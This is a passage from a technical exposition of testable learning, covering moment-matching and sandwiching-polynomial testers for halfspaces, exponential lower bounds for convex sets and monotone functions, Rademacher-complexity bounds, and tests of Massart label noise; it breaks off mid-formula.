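Gollakota and colleagues reduced the exponent from Õ(1/ε⁴) to Õ(1/ε²) by using a stronger kind of approximation. Chebyshev's inequality is a familiar example. Let f(z) be 1 when |z| ≥ 3 and 0 otherwise. Since f(z) ≤ z²/9 for every z, any distribution with second moment 1 has |z| ≥ 3 with probability at most 1/9. Higher moments give better bounds. If the fourth moment is 3, the probability is at most 0.037 because f(z) ≤ z⁴/81, and a similar bound of degree 8 gives 0.016. These bounds hold for every distribution with the stated moments because each polynomial is at least f everywhere.

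A pair of polynomials p_low and p_up *sandwiches* a classifier f if

p_low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x,

and the average of p_up − p_low under the target distribution is at most ε. The pair has to satisfy the inequalities even where a Gaussian input would almost never fall.

Such a pair is enough to prove that testing works. Let D′ be any input distribution whose moments match the Gaussian's up to the degree of the polynomials. Since f lies between p_low and p_up, the average of |p_up − f| on D′ is at most the average of p_up − p_low. This difference is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments and is the same on D′ as under the Gaussian, at most ε. Hence p_up is close to f on D′, and L1 regression is near-optimal there.

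This does not work for an ordinary approximation p, because |p − f| is not a polynomial. D′ could have all the right moments and still concentrate its probability where p is far from f.

A sample matches moments only approximately. If each moment is off by at most η, the average of a polynomial is off by at most η times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so the sandwiching polynomials' coefficients must not be too large.

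### Duality with moment matching

Constructing sandwiching polynomials directly can be difficult. Gollakota and colleagues prove that it is unnecessary, because two statements about a classifier f are equivalent:

- Every distribution whose moments up to degree k are within η of the target's gives f the same average as the target does, to within ε.
- There are sandwiching polynomials of degree k for f such that each one's average distance from f, plus η times the sum of its absolute coefficients, is at most ε.

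The second statement implies the first by the argument used for Chebyshev's inequality. The converse comes from linear programming. Finding the largest average that f can have under any distribution with approximately the right moments is a maximisation problem with linear constraints. Its dual is to find the polynomial above f that minimises the sum of its average under the target and a penalty for large coefficients. The two problems have the same optimal value, so if no such distribution can raise the average of f by more than ε, a suitable upper polynomial exists. The same argument applied to −f gives the lower polynomial.

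The remaining step is to show that matching moments fix the probability of every halfspace to within ε. Gollakota and colleagues do this with characteristic functions, the averages of e^(isz), where z is the projection v·x and s is a frequency. A Taylor expansion expresses a characteristic function in terms of moments. If the input distribution's moments agree with the Gaussian's up to degree k, their characteristic functions agree closely for frequencies up to the order of √k, so the two distributions look alike at a resolution of about 1/√k. Because a Gaussian has no narrow interval with high probability, the probabilities of halfspaces then differ by at most Õ(1/√k). Setting this bound equal to ε gives k = Õ(1/ε²) and a running time of n^Õ(1/ε²).

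The same bound covers any function of a fixed number of halfspaces, such as an intersection of three. The target can be Gaussian or any other distribution whose projections are anti-concentrated and have tails lighter than exponential, though the exponent grows as the tails get heavier. The tester needs the target's moments as input.

For a single halfspace, this running time is essentially the best possible. The best known agnostic learners that assume Gaussian inputs without testing them have the same running time, so testing adds almost nothing to the exponent. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) describes the question of achieving error opt + ε as essentially resolved. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) notes that sandwiching a halfspace to within additive error ε requires polynomials of degree on the order of 1/ε².

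### How far moment tests are practical

Matching a Gaussian's low-degree moments does not rule out a distribution concentrated on a few points. For example, a coordinate that takes only three values, 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each, has the same moments as a standard Gaussian up to degree 5. With more points, the match extends to higher degrees. Gaussian quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, gives a distribution on 155 points that matches the Gaussian up to degree 309 but still puts 10% of its probability on the point 0. A moment test must therefore go beyond degree 309 to rule out that much probability on one point.

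That is far below 281,000 but still too high to use, because in ten dimensions there are about 10^18 products of degree at most 310. Their averages are also hard to estimate, even in one dimension. Under a Gaussian, the average of x^310 comes mostly from values of |x| around √310 ≈ 17.6, and a value that large occurs less than once in 10^68 draws. No realistic sample would contain one, so the sample average would be far too low.

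Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, and Gollakota and colleagues, present their testers as theorems, without an implementation. An analyst can still screen the inputs by comparing their low-degree moments with those of a Gaussian. In 100 dimensions, there are about 4.6 million moments of degree at most 4, few enough for a computer to handle. If some of them clearly differ from the Gaussian values, the inputs are not Gaussian. Even if they all match, this does not guarantee that opt ≥ err(h) − ε, because the theorems require checking moments of much higher degree.

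Other tests run in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε by accepting a weaker bound than opt + ε. *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) aims for such a test.

### Richer classes

Duality also extends moment tests to classes for which the original proof fails. A polynomial threshold function labels x by the sign of a polynomial p(x), so halfspaces are the degree-1 case. Slot, Tiegel and Wiedmer (2024) prove in *Testably Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* that, for any fixed degree, these functions have a tester–learner pair with running time n^poly(1/ε).

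The direct method used for halfspaces would approximate the sign function by a polynomial in one variable and then substitute p(x) for the variable. Slot and colleagues prove that this cannot work in general. When x is Gaussian, v·x is Gaussian too, but p(x) can have much heavier tails, and for some such distributions no polynomial approximates the sign function well. One counterexample is p(x) = −x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5). They instead show that matching moments fix the probabilities of polynomial threshold functions, and obtain the learner through duality. The degree in their proof is on the order of (1/ε)^392 for quadratic polynomials.

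In *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026) give a simpler construction, with polynomials of much lower degree, for classifiers that depend on only k directions. They first sandwich the classifier between two continuous functions that climb gradually near its boundary, which has to be smooth enough that few inputs fall near it. They then approximate each continuous function by a polynomial inside a large ball and add a second polynomial, tiny near the centre and very large outside the ball, to keep the result on the correct side of the classifier everywhere.

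For arbitrary functions of k halfspaces and a fixed ε, this reduces the degree from exponential in k to Õ(k⁵). For polynomial threshold functions of degree q in k directions, the degree becomes Õ(q⁶k⁵). Low dimension matters because no efficient test exists for general convex sets in n dimensions.

### Accepting more than one marginal

Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the inputs come from exactly the target distribution, and a moment test can reject because of a small defect. Suppose a faulty sensor reports 1,000 for one coordinate in 1% of otherwise Gaussian inputs. The average of that coordinate's square rises from 1 to about 10,000, and the test rejects. Yet a learner that ignored the faulty readings would lose at most about one percentage point of accuracy. Klivans and colleagues call the original definition fragile for this reason. *Tolerant* testable learning requires acceptance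 whenever the inputs are within a small total variation distance of the target. Klivans and colleagues note that sandwiching polynomials are enough for this too, so their degree bounds also apply to tolerant testers.

*Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) replaces the single target marginal with a family of marginals and introduces universal testers, which must accept every marginal in the family. A wider family leads to fewer rejections over harmless violations.

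Diakonikolas and colleagues go further with a tester that accepts every marginal that is *smooth* relative to a Gaussian. Roughly, this means that any event that is very unlikely under the Gaussian is also unlikely under the marginal. For example, the tester accepts a Gaussian whose mean has moved by one standard deviation, although even the first moments are wrong. The cell test for thresholds similarly accepts any density that is not much higher than the uniform one.

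The method divides the space into regions that are thin in a few directions and unrestricted in the others. Within regions that together hold almost all of the probability, the inputs approximately match a Gaussian's low-degree moments in the unrestricted directions. The number of regions does not depend on the dimension. Within a thin region, the algorithm can treat the restricted coordinates as constant and use Gaussian approximations for the rest.

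The wider acceptance comes with a weaker guarantee: the error is at most (1 + c)·opt + ε for a chosen constant c > 0. For functions of k halfspaces, the running time is polynomial in the dimension, with an exponent of Õ(k⁵/c⁴). After acceptance, the lower bound on opt becomes

opt ≥ (err(h) − ε)/(1 + c).

With err(h) = 0.25, ε = 0.01 and c = 0.1, opt is at least 0.218, compared with 0.24 under the standard guarantee.

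## Why some assumptions cannot be tested cheaply

The distribution D̂ picks uniformly from a large fixed pool of Gaussian points and is hard to distinguish from a Gaussian. A halfspace learner still works on D̂, but a learner for a richer class can fail completely. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan use this failure to prove that no efficient test exists for two well-known learners.

One algorithm learns convex sets in n dimensions under a Gaussian marginal, and the other learns monotone functions of n bits when the bits are independent fair coin flips. A function is monotone if changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the label from +1 to −1. For either class, every tester–learner pair needs at least 2^(cn) examples, for some constant c > 0.

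| Class and assumed marginal | Learner that relies on the assumption | Tester–learner pair |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, Gaussian | n^Õ(1/ε²) | n^Õ(1/ε²) is enough |
| Convex sets, Gaussian | n^Õ(√n/ε⁴) | at least 2^Ω(n) |
| Monotone functions, uniform bits | 2^Õ(√n/ε²) | at least 2^Ω(n) |

None of the algorithms in the last two rows is practical. If ε = 0.1 and we ignore the hidden factors, the monotone learner takes time 2^(100√n), which is less than 2^n only when n exceeds 10,000. The gap between the columns still matters because it limits what any general testing method can do.

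### The proof for convex sets

Take n = 1,000 dimensions and suppose that some pair's tester and learner each use at most 10^30 examples. The proof constructs a data distribution on which the pair breaks its guarantee:

1. Draw a pool of M = 2^240 points (about 10^72) from the Gaussian.
2. Label each point +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, and keep that label fixed.
3. Let the data distribution pick a pool point uniformly at random, together with its label.

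The tester almost never draws the same pool point twice. With 10^30 draws from 10^72 points, the chance of a repeat is below one in a trillion. Without repeats, the tester's data is exactly a sample of Gaussian inputs with independent coin-flip labels. Completeness requires the tester to accept such data with probability at least 3/4, whatever the labels are. It therefore accepts the constructed distribution with almost the same probability, averaged over the choice of pool and labels. Examining the labels doesn't help, since they look like coin flips in both situations.

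However, some convex set fits all the labels in the pool, so opt is 0, because no pool point lies in the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex set that contains them). Each pool point u has a hyperplane through it, perpendicular to the line from the origin to u. Another pool point v reaches this hyperplane only if its projection onto the direction of u is at least as long as u. The length of u is typically about √1000 ≈ 32, while the projection of v is a standard normal variable, typically about 1 in size. The probability that v reaches the hyperplane is at most ½·2^(−n/2), or 2^(−501). The pool has fewer than 2^480 ordered pairs of points, so the chance that any point reaches another's hyperplane is below one in a million. If none does, each hyperplane separates its point from all the rest, so the convex hull of the points labelled +1 contains none of the points labelled −1.

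The learner has seen at most 10^30 of the 10^72 labels. The others are independent coin flips, so the training data gives no information about them. The learner's error is therefore almost exactly ½, however much computing time it has.

So for some pool and labelling, the tester accepts with probability well above 1/4 even though opt is 0 and the learner's error is about ½, which contradicts soundness.

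Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's own proof uses a different convex set, a ball with spikes. In high dimension, nearly all Gaussian points have length close to √n, and two independent ones are nearly at right angles. The segment between them therefore passes well inside a ball of radius slightly below √n. As a result, the convex hull of this ball and the points labelled +1 is the ball with a separate spike to each of those points, and the points labelled −1 lie between the spikes. Their theorem covers every pair that uses at most 2^(0.01n) examples in total, for large enough n, and shows that the learner's expected advantage over guessing is exponentially small.

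For monotone functions, the pool consists of random strings of n bits. One string lies below another if it has a 0 wherever the other has a 0. This excludes one of the four combinations of bits at each position, so one random string lies below another with probability (3/4)^n, about 10^(−125) for n = 1,000. In a pool of 2^200 strings, probably none lies below another. Any labelling of the pool then extends to a monotone function. This function labels a string +1 if it equals or lies above some pool string labelled +1. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

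### No general method based on held-out error

In the threshold example, Case A and Case B have the same held-out error, but looking at ten inputs is enough to tell them apart. The convex-set proof gives two distributions that even 10^30 labelled examples are not enough to tell apart. In the first, the inputs are Gaussian and the labels are coin flips, so opt is ½ and the learner has met its guarantee. In the second, the data come from the pool, and opt is 0 even though the held-out error is again about ½.

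Suppose a general method could turn any learner with running time T into a tester–learner pair with running time T^10. Applied to the monotone learner with fixed ε, it would give a pair with running time 2^Õ(√n), since multiplying the exponent by 10 does not change its order. For large n, this contradicts the lower bound. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan conclude that no general method, including any based on cross-validation, can add a test to every learner with only a modest increase in running time. The lower bound still applies if the tester retrains the learner many times, compares its output with other classifiers and inspects every held-out mistake, because these are all computations on labelled examples. Tests for particular learners, such as the moment tests for halfspaces, remain possible.

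The bounds count examples, so they do not depend on any conjecture about computational hardness, and a faster algorithm cannot get around them.

These lower bounds depend on allowing arbitrary labels. If the labels were noise-free, a held-out error of ½ would prove that the learner failed. Under distribution shift, however, the new source provides no labels for measuring this error, and Klivans and colleagues prove that monotone functions then need 2^Ω(n) examples even when the labels are noise-free.

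### Why moment tests fail here

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan call the lower bounds surprising because the learners for convex sets and monotone functions use low-degree polynomial regression, as the halfspace learner does. For halfspaces, checking low-degree moments is enough.

The difference is where the polynomials are inaccurate. Under a Gaussian, a polynomial of degree about √n (for fixed ε) approximates any given convex set's classifier well on average. But it can be far off on a set of inputs with almost no Gaussian probability, and the pool can lie entirely in that set. Anti-concentration limits this for halfspaces, whose boundaries are flat, but the boundary of a convex set can bend around an enormous number of separate points.

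Gollakota and colleagues derive a lower bound on the degree of sandwiching polynomials for convex sets. These polynomials bound a classifier from above and below at every input. If they had degree k and moderate coefficients, a moment test would give a tester–learner pair that uses n^O(k) examples. Any such pair for convex sets needs 2^Ω(n) examples, so k must be at least on the order of n/log n unless the coefficients are unusually large.

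The lower bound also shows how sensitive the monotone learner is to its assumption. A distribution over n bits is k-wise independent if every group of k bits is distributed like k independent fair coin flips. Testing whether a distribution is extremely close to n^0.99-wise independent takes time 2^Õ(n^0.99), which is less than 2^Ω(n). If a monotone learner worked on all such distributions in comparable time, combining it with this test would give a tester–learner pair that contradicts the bound. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan conclude that learning monotone functions on these distributions takes time 2^Ω(n), even though every group of n^0.99 bits is almost perfectly uniform.

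### Rademacher complexity and the number of examples

The pool argument works only for a class that can fit random labels on a very large sample. The Rademacher complexity R_m measures how well a class fits random labels on m inputs drawn from the marginal. Gollakota and colleagues show that it determines, up to squaring, how many examples a tester–learner pair needs.

For the upper bound, suppose R_m is at most ε/5 under the assumed marginal. Then m + O(1/ε²) examples are enough for the following pair:

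1. The tester takes the observed inputs and computes the average correlation that the best classifier achieves with random labels on them. It accepts if this is at most ε/4.
2. The learner returns the classifier in the class that makes the fewest training mistakes.

If the tester accepts, the training error of every classifier in the class is close to its true error. The true error of the classifier with the fewest training mistakes then exceeds the lowest in the class by at most about twice the computed correlation plus a sampling term, a total of at most ε. If the inputs have the assumed marginal, the computed correlation is close to R_m and the tester accepts.

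This test accepts any marginal on which the class cannot fit random labels well, without comparing the inputs with a Gaussian. It certifies only the learner that searches the whole class. In Case A it would accept, because thresholds cannot fit random labels on a large sample from any marginal. The full search would find the perfect cut-off, but the learner that failed searched only a grid.

For the lower bound, suppose R_M is at least 5ε for some M at least on the order of 1/ε², and that M inputs drawn from the assumed marginal are unlikely to contain duplicates. Then any tester-learner pair needs at least on the order of √M examples. The proof again uses a pool of M inputs with random labels. Some classifier in the class has correlation at least 4ε with these labels, so opt is at most ½ − 2ε. A learner given only about √M/100 labels has error above ½ − ε, and the tester accepts because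 its sample contains no repeated inputs.

If M* is the sample size at which the Rademacher complexity falls to about ε, the number of examples a pair needs is therefore between √M* and M*, up to constant factors. The lower bound is a square root because draws from a pool of M points usually begin to repeat after about √M draws, and until then the pool is indistinguishable from the assumed marginal. For convex sets, M* is exponential and so is its square root, so the gap hardly matters. For halfspaces, the Rademacher complexity R_m is at most on the order of √(n/m), so on the order of n/ε² examples are enough. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 examples, up to constant factors.

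The moment tester for halfspaces uses far more examples, n^Õ(1/ε²), because it also has to be fast. To compute the Rademacher complexity of halfspaces on a sample, an algorithm must find the halfspace that best fits random labels. That is an agnostic learning problem with arbitrary inputs, for which no fast algorithm is known.

Gollakota and colleagues obtain a stronger result for classes that shatter the pool, such as convex sets and monotone functions. On the constructed distribution, opt is 0 and the learner's error is above 0.49, so allowing a larger multiple of opt does not help. Even a pair that guaranteed an error of only 10·opt + 0.1 would need exponentially many examples.

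### Why a known marginal makes learning easier

A learner that can assume a known marginal may need far fewer examples. Benedek and Itai showed in 1991 that the number it needs depends on the class's metric entropy. The distance between two classifiers is the probability that they disagree on an input drawn from the marginal. A cover at radius r is a finite list of classifiers such that every member of the class is within distance r of one on the list. The metric entropy at radius r is the logarithm of the length of the shortest such list.

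A learner that knows the marginal can write down a cover before it sees any data, then choose the listed classifier with the fewest training mistakes. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The threshold learner's grid of cut-offs, for example, is a cover at radius 0.005 for uniform inputs, but in Case A the best cut-off is at a distance of at least 0.25 from every cut-off in the grid.

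For convex sets under a Gaussian, low-degree polynomials act as a relatively small cover, and the learner only needs accurate training errors for the classifiers in that cover. This is why 2^Õ(√n) examples are enough for learning (for fixed ε), although convex sets can fit random labels on 2^Ω(n) points. A tester–learner pair may be given a marginal on which the cover fails. Gollakota and colleagues show that such a pair exists only if the training errors of all classifiers in the class are accurate at once (uniform convergence). They compare this gap between learning and uniform convergence with the behaviour of large neural networks, which can fit random labels on their training data and still predict real labels well.

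The lower bound also implies that a testable distributional assumption reduces the number of examples needed at most about quadratically, though it may still save a great deal of computation. If a pair exists that uses m examples, the class cannot fit random labels well on a sample of order m². Choosing the classifier with the fewest mistakes on a sample of that size therefore gives an excess error of order ε on inputs with the assumed marginal.

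A similar limit holds for noise-free labels. Dughmi and Pour discuss an earlier result in which error falls rapidly to 0 for learners that know the marginal, while any learner that does not know it does little better than guess on some distribution. They attribute this gap to marginals that require different learners but cannot be told apart using unlabelled data. They then consider only error bounds that can be certified from unlabelled inputs, meaning bounds that hold for every marginal, on average over samples. A single learner that does not know the marginal can match all such bounds, up to a constant factor and a small additive term, if the number of examples is roughly squared. They also prove that a nearly quadratic increase is sometimes unavoidable.

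### What every tester–learner pair must detect

A pair for halfspaces must be able to detect any halfspace whose probability is far from its Gaussian value. Bun and colleagues prove the same for other classes and reference distributions. They run the pair on an equal mixture of unknown inputs, labelled +1, and reference inputs, labelled −1. This works because the largest such difference in probability over the class, called the fooling distance, determines opt on the mixture.

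Let P be the unknown input distribution and Q the reference distribution, and let p and q be the probabilities that a classifier f outputs +1 under P and Q. It errs on an input from P when it outputs −1 and on an input from Q when it outputs +1, so

err(f) = ½(1 − p) + ½q = ½ − ½(p − q).

The best classifier in the class is the one with the largest p − q. If the class contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, as halfspaces do, the largest p − q is the fooling distance, and

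opt = ½ − ½ · (fooling distance between P and Q).

To detect a distance above γ, the test runs a pair with ε = γ/5 on the mixture. If the pair rejects, the inputs do not match the reference. Otherwise, the pair returns a classifier h, and the test reports a mismatch if h's held-out error is below ½ − 7γ/40.

When P and Q are equal, the mixture has marginal Q and its labels are coin flips. The pair then accepts with high probability, and h has error exactly ½. When the distance is above γ, opt is below ½ − γ/2, so any classifier the pair returns has error below ½ − γ/2 + γ/5 = ½ − 3γ/10. The cut-off lies between these two values, and a held-out set of on the order of 1/γ² examples can separate them. Held-out error is informative in this test because the labels are artificial, so opt is known to be ½ if the distributions match.

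The threshold learner with the cell test is a pair with ε = 0.04 relative to uniform inputs, so it can detect distances above γ = 0.2. Suppose the unknown inputs have density 2x on [0, 1]. An input is then at least 0.5 with probability 0.75, compared with 0.5 for uniform inputs, so the distance is 0.25. The fullest cell of the mixture holds about 1.5% of the inputs, so the cell test accepts. The learner then returns a cut-off near 0.5, whose error is about 0.375, below the test's limit of 0.465. If the unknown inputs are uniform on [0.50, 0.51), as in Case A, one cell holds more than half of the mixture and the pair rejects.

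At a minimum, a pair that accepts the mixture must detect when a classifier in the class clearly separates the two distributions.

This gives another explanation of the lower bound for convex sets. The convex hull of the whole pool has probability 1 under D̂ but almost 0 under the Gaussian, because a fresh Gaussian point is very unlikely to lie inside the hull. A convex set therefore separates the two distributions almost perfectly, and any pair for convex sets would have to detect the difference, which takes on the order of √M inputs. Halfspaces cannot separate the two distributions if the pool is large enough.

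More generally, Bun and colleagues prove that detecting a fooling distance of ε takes at least on the order of √m inputs if m is at least on the order of 1/ε² and R_m is above 4ε under the reference distribution. Their proof splits a sample of m reference inputs into two random halves. Some classifier in the class separates the halves, so at least one half differs from the reference, but a tester with far fewer than √m draws cannot detect the difference.

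Building a pair requires detecting the distance, but detecting it can be much easier than building the pair. For unions of k intervals on a line and fixed ε, on the order of √k inputs are enough to test the distance, while learning the class takes on the order of k labelled examples. With k = 10,000, that is 100 inputs and 10,000 labelled examples, up to constant factors.

Researchers do not yet know which classes and reference distributions allow a computationally efficient test of this kind. Bun and colleagues suggest adapting refutation complexity, the number of examples that an efficient refutation algorithm needs. It would need adapting because it can be far lower than the number of examples needed for testing, as it is for monotone functions. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* points out that refutation for this class takes only 2^Õ(√n) examples under uniform bits,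 because an ordinary agnostic learner can do it. Testing the fooling distance for the same class takes 2^Ω(n) examples.

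## Testing label noise and accepting weaker guarantees

The moment test for halfspaces ignores the labels, so when it accepts a set of inputs, the learner's guarantee has to hold for every labelling of them. Because the guarantee is so general, the test and its learner need n^Õ(1/ε²) time in n dimensions. Much faster halfspace learners exist, but their guarantees assume something about the label noise as well as the inputs. Testing the inputs alone cannot show that such a learner succeeded, because the noise assumption can fail even when the inputs are perfectly Gaussian.

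A test that also uses the labels can check both assumptions. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan allow such tests but require them to accept whenever the inputs have the assumed marginal, whatever the labels are. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this completeness condition, requiring acceptance only when the inputs and the noise both satisfy the learner's assumptions. The soundness guarantee still covers every data distribution.

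The weaker completeness requirement allows a faster test. An analyst can run the fast test first and use the slow agnostic tester–learner pair only if the fast test rejects.

### Massart noise

Random classification noise flips every label with the same probability, as in Case B of the threshold example. Massart noise lets the probability vary with the input. A halfspace f determines the correct labels, and the observed label of x is wrong with probability η(x), which can range from 0 to a bound η₀. A rater who mislabels 30% of blurred images and no sharp ones produces Massart noise with η₀ = 0.3. Goel and colleagues study halfspaces through the origin, Gaussian inputs and η₀ = ½ − c for a constant c > 0.

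Every label is more likely right than wrong, so no classifier has a lower error than f, and opt is the average of η(x). If half of the rater's images are blurred, opt is 0.15. The bound η₀ alone does not determine opt. With η₀ = 0.3 and a held-out error of 0.25, the excess error could be anything from 0 to 0.25.

An algorithm from 2020 learns halfspaces through the origin under these assumptions in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. Nobody can check the noise assumption directly, because that would mean estimating how often each input's label is wrong, and a Gaussian sample never contains the same input twice. Goel and colleagues instead test the consequences of the assumption that matter for the classifier's error.

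### Comparing a candidate with every rival

Thresholds illustrate what the test has to establish. Suppose the learner returns the cut-off 0.51. Any other cut-off disagrees with it only on inputs between the two, and exactly one of them is right on each of those inputs. The other cut-off therefore has a lower error only if 0.51 is wrong on more than half of them. In Case B, where noise flips 25% of the labels, 0.51 is wrong on about a quarter of the inputs in any such interval, so no other cut-off does better. In Case A, 0.51 is wrong on every input between 0.5075 and 0.51, so 0.5075 does better.

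The same accounting works for halfspaces. Let v be the candidate's weight vector and v′ a rival's. Let b be the fraction of examples on which v is wrong and v′ is right, and let g be the fraction on which v is right and v′ is wrong. Then

err(v) = err(v′) + b − g = err(v′) + 2b − (b + g).

The sum b + g is the fraction of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. Certifying v requires an upper bound on b and a lower bound on b + g that together keep 2b − (b + g) below about 2ε for every v′.

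If the inputs are Gaussian, the disagreement is θ/π, where θ is the angle between v and v′, so an angle of 36° gives a disagreement of 0.2. If the candidate is the true halfspace and noise flips each label independently with probability 0.25, then b = 0.05 and g = 0.15, and the rival's error is ten percentage points higher than the candidate's.

On real data, the test has to verify such bounds for all rivals at once. Checking the rivals one by one takes time exponential in n.

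### The disagreement test

Goel and colleagues' disagreement test takes the candidate v and a set of inputs. If the test accepts, the disagreement between v and every v′ on those inputs is within a factor of 1 ± μ of θ/π, plus or minus ε.

The test divides the space into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary, so that v·x is nearly constant in each strip. The candidate gives every input in a strip the same label. The rival gives the opposite label to inputs far enough out in one direction, which form a halfspace within the strip. If v·x is about s, with s positive, these are the inputs whose projection onto the part of v′ perpendicular to v is below −s/tan θ. For θ = 45°, they make up 31% of the strip's Gaussian inputs when s = 0.5 and 2.3% when s = 2.

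A strip has some width, so s varies slightly within it. The edge nearer the candidate's boundary gives an upper bound on the disagreement, and the farther edge gives a lower bound. With ε = 0.01, about 920 strips of width 0.01 together cover 4.6 standard deviations on each side of the boundary, and the test checks the two remaining ends separately.

The algorithm has v, so it can compute which strip each input is in. v′ is unknown, but moments cover every direction at once, so within each strip the test compares the averages of low-degree products of coordinates with their Gaussian values. The degree, C/μ⁴ for a constant C, does not grow as ε shrinks, so the running time is polynomial in 1/ε.

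For random classification noise, the algorithm runs the test twice, once on all the inputs and once on the inputs that v misclassifies. If v is the true halfspace, noise picks the misclassified inputs independently of their position, so they are also a Gaussian sample. The algorithm also checks that v misclassifies at most a fraction ½ − c of the examples. If everything passes,

2b − (b + g) ≤ [(1 − 2c)(1 + μ) − (1 − μ)]·θ/π + 2ε.

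With μ = c, the bracket equals −2c², so no rival's error is more than 2ε below the candidate's.

The formula also shows why the bounds have to be tight. The bracket becomes positive once the upper bound on disagreement exceeds twice the lower bound at 25% noise, or 1.11 times the lower bound at 45% noise. Earlier disagreement tests gave only upper bounds, which were off by an unspecified constant factor.

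The polynomial running time is still far from practical here. For 25% noise, μ = 0.25 and the degree is 256 even if C is 1. In 100 dimensions, there are roughly 10^90 products of coordinates of degree at most 256.

### Why the spectral test must survive removal of points

The second run of the disagreement test fails under Massart noise. Suppose noise flips 30% of the labels where the first coordinate is positive and none elsewhere. All the inputs that the true halfspace misclassifies then have a positive first coordinate, so they are clearly not Gaussian. The disagreement test would reject them, even though the data satisfy the Massart assumption and completeness requires the test to accept.

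Massart noise has an equivalent description that suggests a better test. Each label is first flipped independently with probability η₀, and an adversary then restores any of the flipped labels to their correct values. In the example, the adversary restores all the flipped labels where the first coordinate is negative. The inputs that still have wrong labels are a Gaussian sample from which the adversary has removed points of its choice. If the test accepts a sample, it must therefore also accept every subset of that sample, a property that Goel and colleagues call monotonicity under removal.

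Comparing moments does not have this property, because removing inputs with negative coordinates raises an average that should be 0. Goel and colleagues' spectral test uses only sums of squares, which removing a point can never increase. For every polynomial q of bounded degree, it checks that the total of q(x)² in each strip is not much larger than it would be for a Gaussian sample of the largest allowed size. One calculation of a matrix's largest singular value per strip covers all the polynomials at once.

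The test gives an upper bound, but no lower bound, on the number of misclassified inputs in any region of disagreement. An upper bound is enough for b. The lower bound on b + g comes from running the disagreement test on all the inputs, which remain Gaussian under Massart noise.

The complete algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the Massart learner to obtain a candidate v very close to the true halfspace, if there is one.
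2. Run the disagreement test on all the inputs.
3. Reject if v misclassifies more than a fraction ½ − c/2 of the examples.
4. Set aside the misclassified inputs in a very thin band around v's boundary, and reject if they make up more than O(ε) of the sample.
5. Run the spectral test on the other misclassified inputs, and accept if it accepts.

Step 4 is necessary because the learner only approximates the true halfspace, so v can misclassify correctly labeled inputs very close to the boundary.

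### What the certificate covers

Acceptance certifies that no halfspace through the origin has an error more than ε below the candidate's on the given data set. This guarantee holds for any data set, even if the inputs are not Gaussian, the noise is not Massart noise and the examples are not independent. With enough independent examples, it also applies to the distribution they came from.

The algorithm in *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* also reaches opt + ε in polynomial time under Massart noise, but Goel and colleagues point out that its guarantee requires a promise that the noise is Massart. Someone diagnosing a failed classifier would then have to assume part of what they are trying to find out.

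Acceptance shows that no halfspace through the origin does much better on the data than the candidate, though one with a nonzero threshold might. It does not prove that the noise satisfies the Massart condition. Either the inputs or the noise can cause a rejection, and the candidate may still be near-optimal when that happens.

Goel and colleagues compare the running times of learning with and without a test, for halfspaces through the origin and Gaussian inputs. The lower bounds apply to statistical query algorithms.

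| Noise assumption | Learning alone | Learning with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Massart, rate at most ½ − c | polynomial in n and 1/ε | polynomial in n and 1/ε |
| Massart, rate up to ½ | n^O(log(1/ε)) · 2^poly(1/ε); at least n^Ω(log(1/ε)) | n^Õ(1/ε²); at least n^Ω(1/ε²) |
| None | n^Õ(1/ε²); at least n^Ω(1/ε²) | n^Õ(1/ε²); at least n^Ω(1/ε²) |

The first row treats c as a constant. For small c, the time with a test grows as (n/ε)^poly(1/c).

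Testing makes a large difference only when the noise rate can reach ½. With ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so the exponents of n differ greatly.

### When the labels are coin flips

In the extreme case of Massart noise, the noise rate is ½ everywhere, so every label is a fair coin flip. Learning is then trivial because every halfspace has error ½, but certifying that a given halfspace is near-optimal takes superpolynomial time, at least for statistical query algorithms or under a standard assumption from cryptography.

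The proof uses the tester–learner pair for refutation just as it would use an agnostic learner, by measuring the classifier's error on fresh examples. The only difference is that a rejection also counts as evidence of structure, because the pair must accept Gaussian inputs with coin-flip labels.

A fast pair would therefore quickly distinguish coin flips from labels that some halfspace predicts with error clearly below ½ − ε. But earlier proofs that agnostic learning is hard use distributions that the algorithms covered by those proofs cannot distinguish from coin flips, so the lower bounds for agnostic learning also apply to certification.

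This is the hardest case in which to tell whether a classifier's high error is due to its class. The held-out error is ½, and the correct diagnosis is that no halfspace can do better. Testing the inputs can't distinguish the two cases, because the inputs are exactly Gaussian in both. With 25% noise, the true halfspace has lower error than any other by a margin that grows with the angle between them, and the test can use this margin. With coin-flip labels, the margin is 0 for every other halfspace, so the candidate doesn't indicate where a better one would lie if one existed.

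The obstacle is computation, since an exhaustive search would need only on the order of n/ε² examples.

### Two lower bounds with different conditions

The **statistical query bound** does not depend on a conjecture. For ε no smaller than a small negative power of n, a statistical query algorithm must either make 2^(n^Ω(1)) queries or use averages accurate to n^(−Ω(1/ε²)). Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the second option requires n^Ω(1/ε²) examples. The bound covers moment methods and gradient descent, but an algorithm outside the statistical query model could be faster.

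The **cryptographic bound** covers every algorithm but depends on the assumption that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. In LWE, an algorithm receives random vectors x of n integers modulo q, each paired with a number y. It must decide whether every y is random or whether y = x·s plus a small error, modulo q, for one hidden vector s. Goel and colleagues assume that this takes time 2^Ω(n^γ) for every γ below 1, when q is polynomial in n and the errors are of order √n.

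Under this assumption, certification takes time at least

min{ n^Ω((1/(ε√log n))^α), 2^(n^0.99) }

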